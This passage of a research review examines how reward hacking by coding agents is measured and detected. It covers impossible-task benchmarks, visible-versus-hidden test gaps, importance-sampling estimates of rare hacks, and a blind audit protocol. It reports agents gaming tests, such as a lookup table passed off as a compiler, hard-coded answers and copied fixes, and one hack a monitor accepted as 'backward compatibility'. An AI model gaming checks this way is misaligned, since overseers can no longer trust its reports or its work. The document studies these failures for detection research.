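Another way to obtain known hacks is to make honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. In one task, a function should return 2 for a given input, but the altered test expects 3. A "conflicting" version of each task keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. The agent's instructions are to follow the specification and to stop if the tests are wrong, so an agent that passes has broken them.

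In 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the short contest problems with one altered value. In 2026, Roth and colleagues tested the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which hacked 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks.

Hacking rates were lower on Anthropic's own impossible coding tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the company's system card, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of them, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged hacking. The older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

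These numbers don't establish a trend, because small changes in the set-up affect them so much. On the conflicting contest problems, changing the prompt moved GPT-5's hacking rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help lowered its rate from 54% to 9%.

The benchmark is useful for testing detectors because it supplies hacks without anyone having to recognise them. Zhong and colleagues collected 2,371 passing rollouts on the impossible SWE-bench tasks and 193 on the contest problems, then asked two language models to find the cheating. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on contest problems. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

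One miss shows why the larger tasks were harder. The task was to replace outdated option names in Django, a web framework, but the altered test passed only if the outdated name took priority. The agent wrote code that passed the test and justified it as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted that justification. A reviewer searching for hacks might well have accepted it too, so a set of hand-labelled examples would probably not have included this miss.

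Impossible tasks also give an imperfect count of hacks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld point out that many of the recorded hacks consist of correcting a wrong test, which is arguably desirable even though the prompt forbids it. An agent that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest. So does an agent that copies the original bug fix from the git history, because the researchers kept only those altered SWE-bench tasks that this fix fails. The benchmark therefore can't measure whether a detector would have caught the copying.

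### When visible and hidden results differ

On ordinary tasks, a developer can hold back some of the tests and look for solutions that pass only the visible ones. For a benchmark with many tests per task, the size of the difference is:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as this gap. In its 30 tasks, an agent builds whole systems, such as a database or a compiler. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features in ways the specification requires.

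The method exposed one agent that was supposed to write a C compiler but instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the lookup table because it had a higher visible score.

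Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gaps came from programs whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results couldn't use columns produced by its code for joining tables. Zhao and colleagues call this a moderate form of reward hacking, though they acknowledge that the agent wasn't deliberately gaming the tests. It could equally be ordinary bad engineering. When they made tests of combined features visible, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, but it barely changed on several other tasks, which suggests that the features in those tasks were simply hard to combine.

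EleutherAI ran into the same problem during reinforcement learning. Each of its coding problems has a deliberately flawed grader and a secure one, and the difference between their rewards was supposed to measure hacking. Many of the differences came from honest but buggy solutions that passed the flawed grader because it had too few tests. A detector that correctly classified these solutions as honest would appear to have missed hacks.

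In EvilGenie, fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. On review, seven were hacks, three were heuristics that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or overlooked an unusual case. Treating all fourteen as hacks would make a perfect detector's recall appear to be 50%, or 71% if the heuristics count as hacks.

Hidden tests also miss hacks other than copied bug fixes. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed both the visible and hidden tests, and some of its hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so none of these produced a gap between visible and hidden test results.

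### Estimating the rate of a hack before it appears

All these methods need hacks that have already happened. In a second study, EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of a hack while it is still too rare to observe. If a policy hacks once in a million attempts, 10,000 rollouts will usually contain no examples. The researchers therefore started the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to a hack, let the model continue, and corrected for how unlikely it was to have written that text itself. This technique is called importance sampling:

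estimated rate = (1/*m*) Σ *E*ᵢ × *p*(*y*ᵢ)/*q*(*y*ᵢ)

Here *m* is the number of attempts, *y*ᵢ is the opening text of attempt *i*, and *E*ᵢ is 1 if the attempt ends in a hack and 0 otherwise. The model under study writes the opening with probability *p*, and the source of the openings writes it with probability *q*. If the model is 10,000 times less likely than the source to write each opening, and 20% of the attempts end in a hack, the estimated rate is 0.2/10,000, or one in 50,000.

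The estimate is useful only if the openings resemble what the model might write. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on coding questions paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between. When the copy was then allowed to reason, it often reasoned towards an exploit in a style still close to the original model's. EleutherAI used the first few words of this reasoning as openings and called the method reasoning interpolation.

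They tested it on GPT-OSS-20B at several points as the model learned to hack. It learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, not by reinforcement learning.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The early estimates were about 100 to 100,000 times too low. In a run of 100,000 rollouts, the first estimate predicts essentially no hacks, while the measured rate implies about 29. A late estimate exceeded 100%, which can happen when a few openings with very large weights dominate the average.

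The method may have failed because the openings steered the model towards deliberate hacking, whereas the model seemed to reach its early hacks by accident. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of hacks had no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning, compared with only 16.7% by checkpoint 44.

EleutherAI's more modest aim was to follow the trend. For each kind of exploit, the researchers used the slope of the early estimates to predict whether the model would eventually use it in more than 10% of attempts. By the second cutoff, at checkpoint 14, the AUROC was 1, but there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negatives were from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI considers the test much easier than predicting what will emerge within one reinforcement learning run.

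Even an accurate low estimate wouldn't prove a run safe. Prime Intellect, an AI company, planted hidden rewards for certain keywords and found that reinforcement learning could amplify patterns that were almost absent at the start. Their initial frequency helped predict which ones would emerge, but no frequency was low enough to make a hack safe to ignore. Reasoning interpolation also needs examples of each exploit to train the copy, so it can't estimate the rate of a hack that nobody has thought of.

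### Planted loopholes and the ones policies find

Recall on planted hacks is informative about novel ones only if the two are similar. Real reward hacking has been found among submissions to the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, the benchmark that Roth and colleagues adapted. Most often, the agents had looked up solutions on the internet. The planted hack of reading a solution in `admin/` is similar in one respect, because it also gives the agent an existing solution.

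But a labelled folder in the workspace is much easier to find than a commit that no branch points to. When agents had only the general warning, half of the first accesses to the planted files came in the first quarter of the rollout. A policy that has to search for a leak leaves a longer and different record, so a detector could do well on one kind of record and badly on the other.

The choice of loophole also changes which models appear to hack. Among the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on several benchmarks, GLM-5.2 hacked most often when the solution was in a folder and least often on ImpossibleBench. On EvilGenie, none of the four hacked more than 2% of the time. Agents opened the planted folder more often on harder tasks, but cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. If behaviour varies this much between loopholes, a detector's recall probably does too.

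In EleutherAI's first study, Qwen 3 models learned the planted exploits very slowly under reinforcement learning, even though the problem descriptions contained hints about them. Much of the extra reward came instead from tests that were unintentionally weak.

Loopholes that nobody planted are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) audited 1,860 command-line tasks in the same way as Bercovich and colleagues and found loopholes in 409 of them (22%). These loopholes are more realistic than a planted folder, but the agents were told to look for them, and an LLM judge decided which passing rollouts were hacks. A manual check of 49 of the hackable tasks found no false positives. The paper does not report a similar check of the passes the judge called legitimate, so any hack that fooled the judge would be missing from the collection.

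### A blind test on hacks found later

A better test would use hacks that nobody knew about when the developer built the detector. Leaving a known source or kind of hack out of the training data imitates this, but the developer still knows the answer and can adjust the detector until it does well. A blind protocol would remove that opportunity:

1. The developer freezes the detector, including its threshold and any prompt, scores every rollout in a pool and deposits the scores with somebody else.
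2. Auditors who can't see the scores search the pool for new kinds of hack. They can compare groups of rollouts, read a random sample, or repair a suspected flaw and run the agents again.
3. For each new kind, the auditors write down a definition and search the whole pool for further examples, so that the test doesn't consist only of the most conspicuous ones.
4. The developer releases the scores, and the auditors calculate recall separately for each new kind, along with the false-positive rate on current honest work.

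The auditors must not start from the detector's alarms, because they would then find only hacks it had already caught. If the detector is a language model, its training data must also predate any public description of the hack. The protocol needs only a score for each rollout, so auditors could test detectors built on all four views against the same set of discovered hacks.

The result would still be somewhat optimistic, because hacks that the auditors miss are not counted. A general claim would also require finding many kinds of hack. Fifty copied fixes can give a fair estimate of recall on copied fixes, but they are only one kind. Suppose auditors find ten new kinds and the detector recognises them all. Even if those ten are a random sample of new kinds, the detector could still miss up to 26% of new kinds, at 95% confidence.

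No published study appears to have scored a frozen detector on hacks that a later audit discovered. Hall and Thompson did the reverse when they ran newer models on METR's older collection of hacks. A developer could try the protocol on the copied code in Commit0, using a detector that predates the discovery of the copying. Harbor's *rewardhackbench*, a set of 1,000 labelled command-line rollouts for testing LLM judges, is another possible source. It contains 373 cases of reward hacking within a task but only 154 clean rollouts, which is too few to measure a false-positive rate much below 1%.
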